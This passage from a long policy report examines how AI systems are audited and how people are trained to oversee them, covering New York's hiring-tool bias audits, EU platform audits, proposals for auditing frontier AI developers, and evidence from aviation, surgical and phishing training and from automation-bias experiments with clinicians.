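For a small group, these bounds are almost useless. With 5 known applicants, 2 of them selected, and 50 unknown, the group's selection rate could be anywhere from 4% to 95%.

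When a tool gives each applicant a score instead of a yes or no, the audit is based on the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants. This can hide a bias that appears when the employer uses the scores. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median. The two rates are equal, so their ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 0.16 for men and 0.04 for women, and the ratio is 0.25.

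### Why a missing audit proves little

*Null Compliance* reports that, five months after enforcement began, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work. They found 18 audit reports (about 5% of the sample) and 13 notices (about 3%). The paper's title refers to the difficulty of interpreting the absence of both documents from the other employers' websites.

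If an employer has no audit on its website, it might not use automated tools, it might have posted the report where applicants won't find it, or it might have decided that the law doesn't apply. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. One employer may therefore need an audit for a model that another can use without one. The law doesn't cover a company whose recruiters weigh the software's score and the interview equally, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

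Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A published audit with a low ratio could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs far more. Employers who expect bad results are the least likely to publish, so the published audits probably make hiring software look fairer than it is.

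### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. The city has no central archive, and some employers had overwritten the previous year's report. The team found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, although an industry survey found that over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law.

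Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study's finding that 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because each report contains many ratios. The earlier study had 386 ratios from 13 distinct reports, so the remaining 4% amounts to about 15, or more than one per report on average. With so many comparisons, some low ratios would occur by chance. The low ratios in the larger study all involved race, or race and sex combined, and none came from comparing men with women overall.

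Missing data make these figures hard to trust in either direction. In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the sex or race of some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. That calculation assigns all the unknown applicants to whichever group is being tested, which can't be true of every group at once. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

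An audit can use data that is unrelated to the employer's practice. The law allows invented "test data" when there are too few real records, and the city sets no standard for producing it. About 16% of the reports used test data. In some cases, the auditors had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results could not show how the tool treats people.

Most reports used records of real applicants, but auditors may pool these from several employers. A company using a tool for the first time can rely on an audit that includes no data from its own applicants. Four large companies that used tools from the vendor HireVue posted reports that appeared to share results from the same analyses, and readers could not tell how much of the data came from each company.

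The audits also showed signs of careless or inconsistent work. More than half reported an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate, as the law requires. One auditor declared that tools "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, despite the requirement for a new audit every year.

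*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) lists three conditions for audits in aerospace: independent outside auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and tests at the level where the fault would occur. New York's bias audits do not meet the third condition, and better arithmetic would not fix that. Whether an employer discriminates depends on the tool, the cutoff the employer sets, and what recruiters do with the scores, but the audit covers only the tool. It also leaves out disability and age.

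### Who checks the auditors

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection could, in principle, catch poor audits. New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

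This works much like a backcheck, since a second team measured the same cases and got a very different answer. The 17 possible breaches have not been proved. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the auditors' independence, the data and methods, the quality of the audits and how companies had posted them. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and gains if employers expect stricter enforcement.

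The department chose its 32 companies from lists of employers that had published audits, so its review couldn't have detected employers that broke the law in the simplest way, by using a hiring tool without publishing an audit.

For those employers, the department relied on complaints, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even if the hotline worked, most breaches would go unreported, because an applicant who gets no notice has no reason to suspect that software rejected her.

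*Null Compliance* described the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to train staff, track complaints and consult the city's technology office. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody reports. It also would not commit to investigating all 17 potential problems.

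The department has since gained a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a new commissioner known for aggressive enforcement, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The commissioner's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, pricing and subscriptions. But Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described enforcement of Local Law 144 as quiet in August 2026. The larger budget will improve the audits only if the department spends some of it on re-examining them.

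Other states have not copied the audit requirement. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned AI that has a discriminatory effect on employment decisions, and it requires employers to notify workers when they use AI. Connecticut's new law, whose employment rules take effect in October 2027, also relies on notices. It lets courts consider an employer's testing for bias in discrimination claims. This gives employers a reason to test voluntarily, but they can keep a bad result to themselves. In New York, a published audit mainly gives evidence to an employer's opponents.

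### Audits of large platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies use AI to recommend posts and videos, target advertisements and remove illegal content. They must assess and take steps to reduce the risks their services create, for instance to elections or children. Article 37 also requires them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year.

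The platform chooses the auditor, as a New York employer does, but Article 37 has more safeguards. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and can't sell any for 12 months afterwards. The same firm can't audit a platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. These rules remove some conflicts of interest, but the auditor still has an interest in being hired again.

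Auditors have far better access than in New York. The platform must let them see all relevant data and enter its premises, and it must answer their questions. The audit also covers much more than a table of selection rates, because the auditors assess whether the platform complies with each of its duties of care under the act. They then give an overall opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the platform has a month to report how it has acted on the recommendations or to justify not doing so. It must later publish both the auditors' report and its own, though it can withhold confidential information.

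Platforms published their first audits in late 2024, and large accounting firms carried out most of them. Under the European Commission's rules, a negative conclusion on any single duty makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that formats one report wrongly can receive the same overall opinion as one that ignores a serious risk to children, so the findings on individual duties are much more informative than the overall opinion.

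The weakest part of the scheme is its criteria. Gujarat's auditors had numerical limits to test against, but the Digital Services Act requires measures against risk to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", which an auditor can't test without first deciding what counts as effective. An auditor who uses the platform's own definition may confirm that staff followed a procedure without learning whether it protected anyone. If auditors choose different benchmarks, nobody can compare their verdicts.

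The Commission is in a good position to check the auditors. It can demand data, inspect a platform's premises and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The act also gives approved researchers a way to get internal data to study risks. The Commission or the researchers could repeat a random sample of an auditor's tests, but the act does not require anyone to do so.

### Audits of frontier developers

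Frontier developers are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. An audit of such a company can examine a model, for example by testing whether it helps people make weapons. It can also examine the company's conduct, such as whether staff investigated warning signs or kept the model's files secure. The rules in force focus on disclosure and model testing, while the strongest proposals would put outside examiners inside the companies.

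| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Role of outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers must describe how they use outside assessors |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to SB 53, with disclosure rather than a compulsory audit |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Act in force; code voluntary | Companies that sign the code generally have outsiders test their riskiest models |
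| FRONTIER Act | Proposed in Congress | A federal regulator would set up evaluations, without binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed in Congress | Advanced models would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that includes the extent to which outside evaluators took part. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially false statement about whether it follows its framework. But the state has no routine way to detect violations, because it has no auditor inside the companies. It relies on incident reports, employees who speak up, and what the companies publish. Like New York's hiring law, SB 53 works best against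 companies that disclose their own faults.

The EU's code of practice goes further for the companies that sign it, which use it to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on the riskiest general-purpose models. Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test such a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator after a proper search. They also agree to give outside evaluators access after release, including to versions with fewer safeguards. Testing those versions is useful because a safeguard that blocks a dangerous answer during a test can hide what the model would do if someone got around it.

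The developer usually selects these evaluators, but under the AI Act the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts who don't depend on the developer for future work. It can also demand access to the model and, since August 2026, fine developers that break the rules. These evaluations are closer to inspections than to yearly audits, because the Commission carries them out when it has doubts about compliance or suspects a serious risk.

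*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a more demanding system, in which auditors would use confidential information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with outside standards. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, leads AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies. The paper defines four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest is an audit of particular systems over a limited time, and the highest is continuous verification designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

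Grading audits this way would make it harder for a company to present a week of testing as a full examination. Readers would also learn how much the auditor could have missed. But access alone does not make an auditor honest, and Gujarat's remedy of assigning auditors at random requires a pool of firms with the right skills and security clearance. Backchecks may be easier to arrange, as long as the second team can test the same version of the model.

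The available standards are a further obstacle to auditing. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most standards for managing AI risk were written for narrower systems, and that there is no stable scientific consensus on the newer ones. An auditor can verify that a developer ran every test it committed to in its framework, but a developer that committed to little will pass easily. Auditing whole AI systems also matters, because a model that passes its tests alone may still cause harm once another company connects it to a hospital's records or a bank's payment software. Yet in a review of 58 works on such audits, Davis and colleagues found that nearly two-thirds propose or discuss an approach instead of applying an existing one.

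Three bills in Congress would replace auditors chosen by developers with public officials. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would give the government the closest view, because its evaluators would work inside the companies and could see how a system behaves in internal use as well as after release. Because the government would pay them, the evaluators would have no commercial motive to be lenient. But evaluators who spend years at one company may come to share its view of its risks, so the government would need to rotate them.

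## How operator training works and what it has achieved in aviation, medicine and workplaces

An audit finding reduces harm only if someone acts on it, and hospitals often act by training staff. Courses are cheap and easy to document, but to prevent harm they have to change what people do at work months later, and few evaluations measure that.

### From the classroom to the ward

Course design starts with task analysis, which breaks a job down into what a person must notice, decide and do, and identifies where it goes wrong. For the nurse with the deterioration model, the analysis might show that she responds well to alerts but rarely checks a patient when no alert has come. She would then need practice in resisting automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The course will leave out any hazard that the analysis misses.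 Instructors also can't teach a fault that the manufacturer hasn't explained to them, a problem that arose with the Boeing 737 MAX.

Instruction can teach the nurse in a few minutes that beta blockers slow the pulse and that the model relies on the pulse. Practice with feedback takes longer. She might read the records of twenty past patients, choose which ones to examine, and then immediately learn which ones were bleeding. Without this feedback, she could reinforce the wrong habit.

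Transfer is the use of the skill on the job. On the ward, the nurse has several patients at once, and nobody warns her when the next one is the kind of case she trained for. Retention is how long she keeps the skill. Because she may see only a few such patients a year, the job gives her little practice, and she needs a refresher before the skill fades too far.

The share of trainees who benefit shrinks at each step. If 90% of nurses learn the skill, 70% of those use it on the ward, and 60% of those still use it six months later, the course has a lasting effect on about 38% of the nurses (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6), even though 90% would have passed a quiz at the end of the session.

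### Four levels of assessment

Evaluators commonly use a four-level scale from the training researcher Donald Kirkpatrick. *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme* (O'Connor, Jones and colleagues, 2012) applied it to the US Navy's aircrew training. The table applies it to the hospital.

| Level | Question | What the hospital could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Did people find the training useful? | Ratings on a form after the session |
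| Learning | Did their knowledge or attitudes change? | Scores on a quiz before and after |
| Behaviour | Do they work differently? | How often nurses examine patients on beta blockers without an alert |
| Outcome | Is there less harm? | How many of these patients deteriorate unnoticed |

Evidence is much scarcer at the bottom of the table than at the top. A trainer can collect reactions and quiz scores from everyone within an hour. Measuring behaviour requires observers or good records weeks after the training. Measuring outcomes requires enough cases of harm to count, and a comparison group, because new equipment, different patients or a change of manager could also explain an improvement.

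People can enjoy a course without learning anything, or pass the quiz without changing how they work, so satisfaction ratings and quiz scores are poor substitutes for measuring behaviour. Many of the workplace studies behind RAND Europe's review measured learning but not whether behaviour changed afterwards.

### Crew resource management

Aviation has the best-known programme for training people to work together safely. In 1979, the US space agency NASA held a conference on its research into airline crashes. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Red Alert* (2006), the research found that more than 60 American jet transport accidents between 1968 and 1976 involved failures in areas such as decision making and leadership. Better flying skills would not have prevented a crash in which the co-pilot saw the problem and said nothing. Civil aviation introduced structured courses, called crew resource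 management (CRM), in the early 1980s.

The Navy adopted CRM later in that decade and built its version on seven skills: decision making, adaptability, situational awareness, mission analysis, communication, assertiveness and leadership. Assertiveness, for example, means that a junior officer who thinks the aircraft is too low tells the captain. Every naval aviator has ground training once a year, and an instructor also assesses the aviator's teamwork during a real or simulated flight and gives feedback.

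O'Connor and colleagues summarise several reviews of CRM in high-risk industries, including a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies. All the reviews found that participants like the training and that it improves their attitudes, knowledge and behaviour. A review of 27 military studies also concluded that CRM had reduced accidents, but the reviews that covered several industries found too little evidence to tell whether it had.

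The Navy's results follow the same pattern. Its aviators gave 51,570 answers to a survey question about whether their unit's CRM programme was improving performance and safety, and the average answer was positive. A knowledge test with 172 respondents and an attitude questionnaire with 553 also gave good results. But O'Connor and colleagues examined accidents from 1997 to 2007 and found no good evidence that the training had affected the accident rate. Of two earlier Navy studies, one reported fewer accidents from aircrew error and the other found no effect.

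These results don't show that CRM fails to prevent accidents, because an effect of a plausible size would be very hard to detect. Suppose an air force has ten accidents a year that better teamwork might prevent, and training reduces them to eight. Annual counts vary by chance, typically by about three in either direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need about 35 years of data before the training and 35 years after it:

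years in each period ≈ 7.84 × (10 + 8) ÷ (10 − 8)² ≈ 35

The 7.84 comes from the chosen significance level and the 80% chance of detection. Over such a long period, the air force would replace its aircraft several times, and any new design could change the accident rate more than the training did.

The Navy has no comparison group to help evaluate its CRM training, because all its aviators receive it from flight school onwards. O'Connor and colleagues considered it unethical to withhold the training from some squadrons. The programme also has 48 versions for different aircraft, so an average result could hide a good version among weak ones.

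### Team training for surgeons

Deaths within a month of surgery are common enough to compare between hospitals. The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for US military veterans, adapted crew resource management (CRM) for its operating theatres, piloting the training from 2003 and starting a nationwide programme in 2006. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) compared 74 hospitals that had started the programme with 34 that had not yet started it. The data covered 182,409 operations, and the study's death rates imply roughly 2,500 to 3,100 deaths.

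Each hospital spent two months preparing for the programme, then closed its operating theatres for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. They learned to challenge each other over safety risks, and to use a checklist to guide a briefing before each operation and a debriefing after it. Coaches then interviewed the teams by telephone four times over the next year. Hospitals had to adopt the briefings, so the programme changed surgical procedure as well as training staff.

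In the trained hospitals, deaths fell by 18% in a year (95% confidence interval 9% to 24%). In the others, they fell by 7%, which could have been chance. Adjusted for how ill the patients were, the rates per 1,000 operations were:

| Hospitals | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 17 | 14 |
| Not yet trained | 15 | 14 |

The death rate fell by two more deaths per 1,000 in the trained hospitals than in the others, but it had also started two per 1,000 higher. Death rates, like injury rates, tend to fall after a bad year, so both groups might have ended at 14 per 1,000 even without training.

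Random assignment would have made such an imbalance unlikely, but the VHA scheduled the training for convenience. Regional directors ranked their preferred dates by how ready their hospitals were, and a hospital that is ready to change may already be improving. The team that planned the schedule did not have the mortality data, so it cannot have used them to pick hospitals.

Neily and colleagues matched hospitals on their earlier death and complication rates, size, complexity and location to try to correct for the differences. After matching, they estimated that mortality declined about 50% more in the trained hospitals, with a confidence interval of 10% to 107%. This largely answers the objection about the starting rates, but matching cannot correct for anything the researchers did not measure, such as a surgical department's motivation.

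They also found 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations for every extra three months in the programme. This is some evidence that the programme reduced deaths, although the hospitals with the most months in it were those that had been ready first. The briefings provide better evidence. Teams reported discovering just before an operation that a patient was on blood thinners, or that the theatre lacked the right equipment. Each discovery removed a specific danger, which is easier to connect to a particular death than a general improvement in teamwork would be.

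Later work leaves the effect on mortality uncertain. *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity* (Young-Xu, Neily and Mills, 2011) also found fewer complications, but it used data from the same study, so the same objection applies. The review *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery* includes a trial by Duclos and colleagues that assigned groups at random. Deaths fell in both arms, with no significant difference between them. The review attributes this to flaws in the trial, including poor blinding of staff and assessors. A simpler explanation is imprecision, since the trial's confidence interval runs from a very large benefit to a substantial harm.

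### Phishing as a test of mass training

Surgical teams are small and highly motivated, whereas most workplace training is a short course for everybody. Safety training alone has a poor record of preventing injuries. Employers can test training more exactly in the case of phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to steal a password or install malicious software. They can randomly assign thousands of staff to different training, send them a harmless imitation of such an email, and count who clicks. This measures real behaviour at work, the third of Kirkpatrick's levels, but not whether fewer attackers break in.

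The most thorough trial of phishing training took place at UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight monthly phishing simulations sent to 19,789 employees in 2023. The hospital had randomly divided staff into five groups. In the control group, employees who clicked on the link saw an error page. In the other four, they saw a training page with either static tips or an interactive exercise, and the content was either general or specific to the email. The industry calls this embedded training, because employees get the lesson as soon as they click the link.

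Employees in the training groups clicked on simulated phishing emails at a rate 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group, a small but statistically significant difference. The content of the email mattered far more. Under 2% of recipients clicked on a fake password notice, while 31% clicked on a fake change to the holiday policy. By the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked on at least one email.

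The training pages had little chance to work. Only people who clicked saw them, typically about a tenth of staff in a given month. More than half of visits ended within ten seconds, and employees completed the training in only 24% of visits.

Staff who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who opened one without finishing. This could be because careful people are more likely to finish exercises. Ho and colleagues doubt it, because people who finished a static page did no better than those who left it early. But staff finished the interactive exercises less often than the static pages, so those who did may have been unusually conscientious. The trial did not randomise who finished, so it can't show whether completing the exercise caused the difference.

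The hospital also required everyone to take an online security course once a year. If the course helped but its effect wore off, people who had just taken it should have clicked less than those who had taken it ten months before. Ho and colleagues found instead that employees more than a year past their last course did about as well as those who had finished within the past month. Lasting benefits could also explain this result, but that is unlikely, since in other studies scores on security quizzes fell back within months. Because the course was compulsory, this part of the study had no untrained group and provides weaker evidence than the trial of embedded training.

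*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a compulsory course at an American financial technology company. About 6,000 employees watched video lectures and took a quiz, another 6,000 also did interactive exercises, and 462 had no training until after the test, in which each employee received one simulated phishing email.

| Group | Clicked | Reported the email |
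|---|---|---|
| Lectures | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| Lectures and exercises | 10.4% | 9.9% |
| No training | 9.8% | 8.9% |

None of the differences between the groups was significant. The title overstates what the trial can show about training in general, because the untrained group was so small. Training could still have cut clicks by about two percentage points, roughly the effect at the hospital. The comparison between the two courses is much more precise, and it shows that adding the exercises changed the click rate by little more than one point at most.

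An earlier Swiss experiment found that training could backfire. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months. Half of them saw a voluntary training page if they fell for a simulated attack. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other half. The page may have reassured people too much. In a later questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% thought it meant the company was protecting them from bad emails.

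The same group at ETH Zurich then tested whether training helps because of its content or because it reminds employees about phishing. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), 4,554 employees received three simulated attacks over six weeks. After a mistake, some got training material and others got a short notice warning of consequences if they failed again. Both groups did better than employees who got neither, and the notice worked at least as well as the training. The researchers conclude that the benefit comes from being reminded that phishing exists. Sending the training material a day later worked as well as sending it immediately, and rewards for reporting suspicious emails made no difference. Making the training compulsory for employees who clicked most did not significantly improve their performance.

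Employees who often click on phishing emails may need protection other than training. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 simulated phishing campaigns at an American university between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked on one email had a 20% chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people, such as their job or their skill with computers. After adjusting for these, the researchers estimated that a click followed by a training page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

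Pages that appealed to emotion or stressed how to report an attack largely removed this effect. But each page came with its own email, so the page's design is hard to separate from the rest of the campaign. Because the university had no group that clicked without seeing a page, the study can't show whether clickers would have done better without the training, as they did in Switzerland.

### Features of training that works

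The surgical programme gave people far more practice and support than the phishing pages did. Surgical teams trained together for a day, practised the briefing they would hold before each operation, and had coaches for a year. The briefing then prompted them to use the training every time they operated. Office workers got a web page in the middle of another task, and most closed it. These differences in training cannot be credited with the whole gap in results, because the surgical study was not randomised and the two programmes had different aims.

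Comparisons within a single study are more reliable than comparisons between studies. In the trial among Indian quarry workers, the intensive course worked better than the single session, which suggests that personal contact and the amount of training matter, though the workers also had protective eyewear to use. Interactivity alone seems to matter less, since Rozema and Davis found almost no benefit from adding exercises to lectures.

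Whether training helps probably depends most on the cause of the error. Even the employees who fell for phishing most often told Lain and colleagues that the training contained nothing new or useful. The researchers describe phishing as a problem of attention rather than knowledge. Another lesson does little for someone who already knows the rule and is in a hurry. Surgical briefings address attention by stopping the whole team at a fixed moment. At the hospital with the deterioration model, training should help nurses who don't know that beta blockers can hide bleeding. If they know but are too busy to check, the hospital would do better to book the examinations automatically.

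### How fast training fades

Most of the evidence on how the effects of training fade concerns knowledge and attitudes. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which scores on security quizzes rose after training but returned to their original level within four to five months, and another in which the gain from a single session disappeared within a month. If the effect of a yearly course lasts only four months, staff get no benefit from it for the remaining eight.

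Civilian pilots also became less positive about CRM's principles over time in one study that O'Connor and colleagues cite, and another study found the same even among people who had regular refreshers. A refresher that repeats the original lecture may therefore not be enough to prevent this.

*Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery* gives one example of patient outcomes after training, from a surgical programme by Forse and colleagues. Mortality fell from 2.7% to 1% nine months after the training but was back up to 1.5% a year later. The study had no random assignment, and the half-point rise could be chance, but it fits the Veterans Health Administration's decision to keep coaching its teams after the training day.

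None of these figures gives a refresher interval that suits every job, because people retain a skill longer if they use it every day. A hospital could find its own interval by testing random groups of nurses on the same practice cases one, three and six months after the course. If scores were steady at three months but had dropped by six, it would schedule the refresher at about three months.

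## Training people to supervise and use AI

The operator of an AI system has to learn when it fails, how to check it, when to override it and how to report a fault. For example, a nurse using a model that predicts patient deterioration must know that a low score is unreliable for patients on beta blockers. She can check a score by examining the patient. Overriding it may mean calling a doctor when the model has sent no alert, so she also needs to know that the hospital will support her if the patient turns out to be fine. A useful fault report lists the patient's drugs, the score and what she found at the bedside, and goes to someone who can raise it with the provider.

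Employers can discourage such reports without meaning to. At a 2024 workshop described in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, said that rewarding people for having no accidents can lead them not to report accidents.

A course can cover these facts in an afternoon, but it is much harder to get people to act on them after months in which the system has almost always been right.

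### Why a reliable system is hard to supervise

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, the operator overlooks a problem because the system gave no alert, as when a nurse walks past a bleeding patient because her phone didn't sound. In a commission error, the operator follows a wrong recommendation, as when the nurse treats that patient for an infection because the software suggested one. A common cause of both is complacency, which means monitoring or checking an automated system too little.

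Rare errors give operators little practice at catching them. If a nurse sees 20 scores in a shift and one score in 200 is wrong, she meets an error about once in ten shifts, and she may never find out that the score was wrong. Every check that confirms a score makes checking look like a waste of time. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a loop in which correct advice builds trust and trust reduces checking. Checking less has no bad consequences for the operator as long as the system keeps working.

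Other tasks also compete for the operator's attention. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once, and that it affects experts as well as beginners. Boredom can have a similar effect. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its operator was looking at a phone. The review concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, but experiments in Berlin, some of them by Manzey's own group, suggest that one kind of training can at least reduce it.

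### Practising on failures

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether people supervise a system better after seeing it fail. They trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a fault occurred, such as a leaking valve, an automated aid raised the alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair.

The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter gave them feedback on how many faults they had detected. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. It later missed another and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

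| Event in the test | Students who had only a warning | Students who had also met missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Aid misses a fault for the first time | 80% overlooked it | 18% overlooked it |
| Aid misses another fault | 22% overlooked it | 18% overlooked it |
| Aid gives a wrong diagnosis | About 74% followed it | About 74% followed it |

Students who encountered faults that the system missed during training made far fewer omission errors at the first miss afterwards, but just as many commission errors. The groups were small, but the difference at the first miss is too large to be due to chance. By the next miss, students who had received only a warning did almost as well, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first. In a hospital, a patient could die from that first miss, which is a good reason to teach the lesson in training.

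In an earlier experiment, summarised by Bahner and colleagues, Manzey, Bahner and Hüper exposed trainees to false diagnoses instead of missed faults. These trainees later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only heard a warning, but they did not watch the system more closely when the aid gave no alert. People seem to lose trust only in the function they have seen fail. If a hospital's software raises alerts and suggests causes, the practice cases should include patients the software missed and wrong suggestions.

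Manzey and colleagues later tested 88 students to measure how seeing a false diagnosis affects commission errors. The aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. Of the 44 students who had never seen it fail, 9 followed the advice, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen a wrong diagnosis at the start. In the longer sessions, trust in the aid slowly recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, but these students kept checking nearly everything. The sessions lasted at most a couple of hours, so they can't show whether one bad experience in training would keep a nurse checking for a year.

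Checking does not always help either. In another of the group's experiments, 11 of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had first opened every display they needed to see that it was wrong. In the 88-student experiment, five students made the same mistake, and four of them could not correctly recall what they had just looked at. The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Requiring the nurse to open the patient's chart would not prevent it, but having her write down what the readings suggest before she sees the score might help.

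### Trained doctors and wrong advice

A language model's wrong answers can read as fluently as its right ones, which makes them harder to spot than a broken valve. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate answers critically.

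Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual resources. Half of the doctors received the model's own recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
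| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After adjustment, the gap in reasoning scores was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the scores average all six cases, and the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those three was about 28 points. The doctors did not have to use the advice, but about 70% of them consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

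The trial shows that wrong AI advice can still mislead doctors after a 20-hour course. It can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it, and flawed advice might have hurt untrained doctors more. The gap also combines two effects, because the doctors given flawed advice were misled on three cases and also missed the good advice their colleagues received. A group working without AI would have separated these effects.

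A later trial of similar design, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether a prompt at the moment of decision adds anything to training. It gave 72 doctors trained in AI advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, which the researchers derived from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (1.4 to 13.9). Unlike a course taken beforehand, the traffic light could show doctors which answers deserved doubt.

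### Trained and untrained users compared

The few studies that compare trained and untrained users of current AI are small, and the two most direct ones involve school pupils.

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned Estonian pupils aged 18 or 19 to read either a short introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also covered how it works, its limitations and how to use it wisely. The pupils then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong.

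| Pupils | Accepted wrong advice | Rejected correct advice |
|---|---|---|
| Longer text (19 pupils) | 49% | 37% |
| Short introduction (17 pupils) | 56% | 19% |

Only the difference in the last column was statistically significant. With the columns combined, pupils given the longer text responded correctly to 57% of the recommendations and the others to 62.5%, so the longer text may have done slightly more harm than good. But the trial was too small to rule out a large benefit. The figures for wrong advice are compatible with anything from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13. The pupils also spent only about four minutes reading the longer text.

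*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils practised judging whether a prompt contained enough information, whether the answer met their goal and what to do if it didn't. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers supplied a prompt for each problem and made half of them too vague to produce a good answer.

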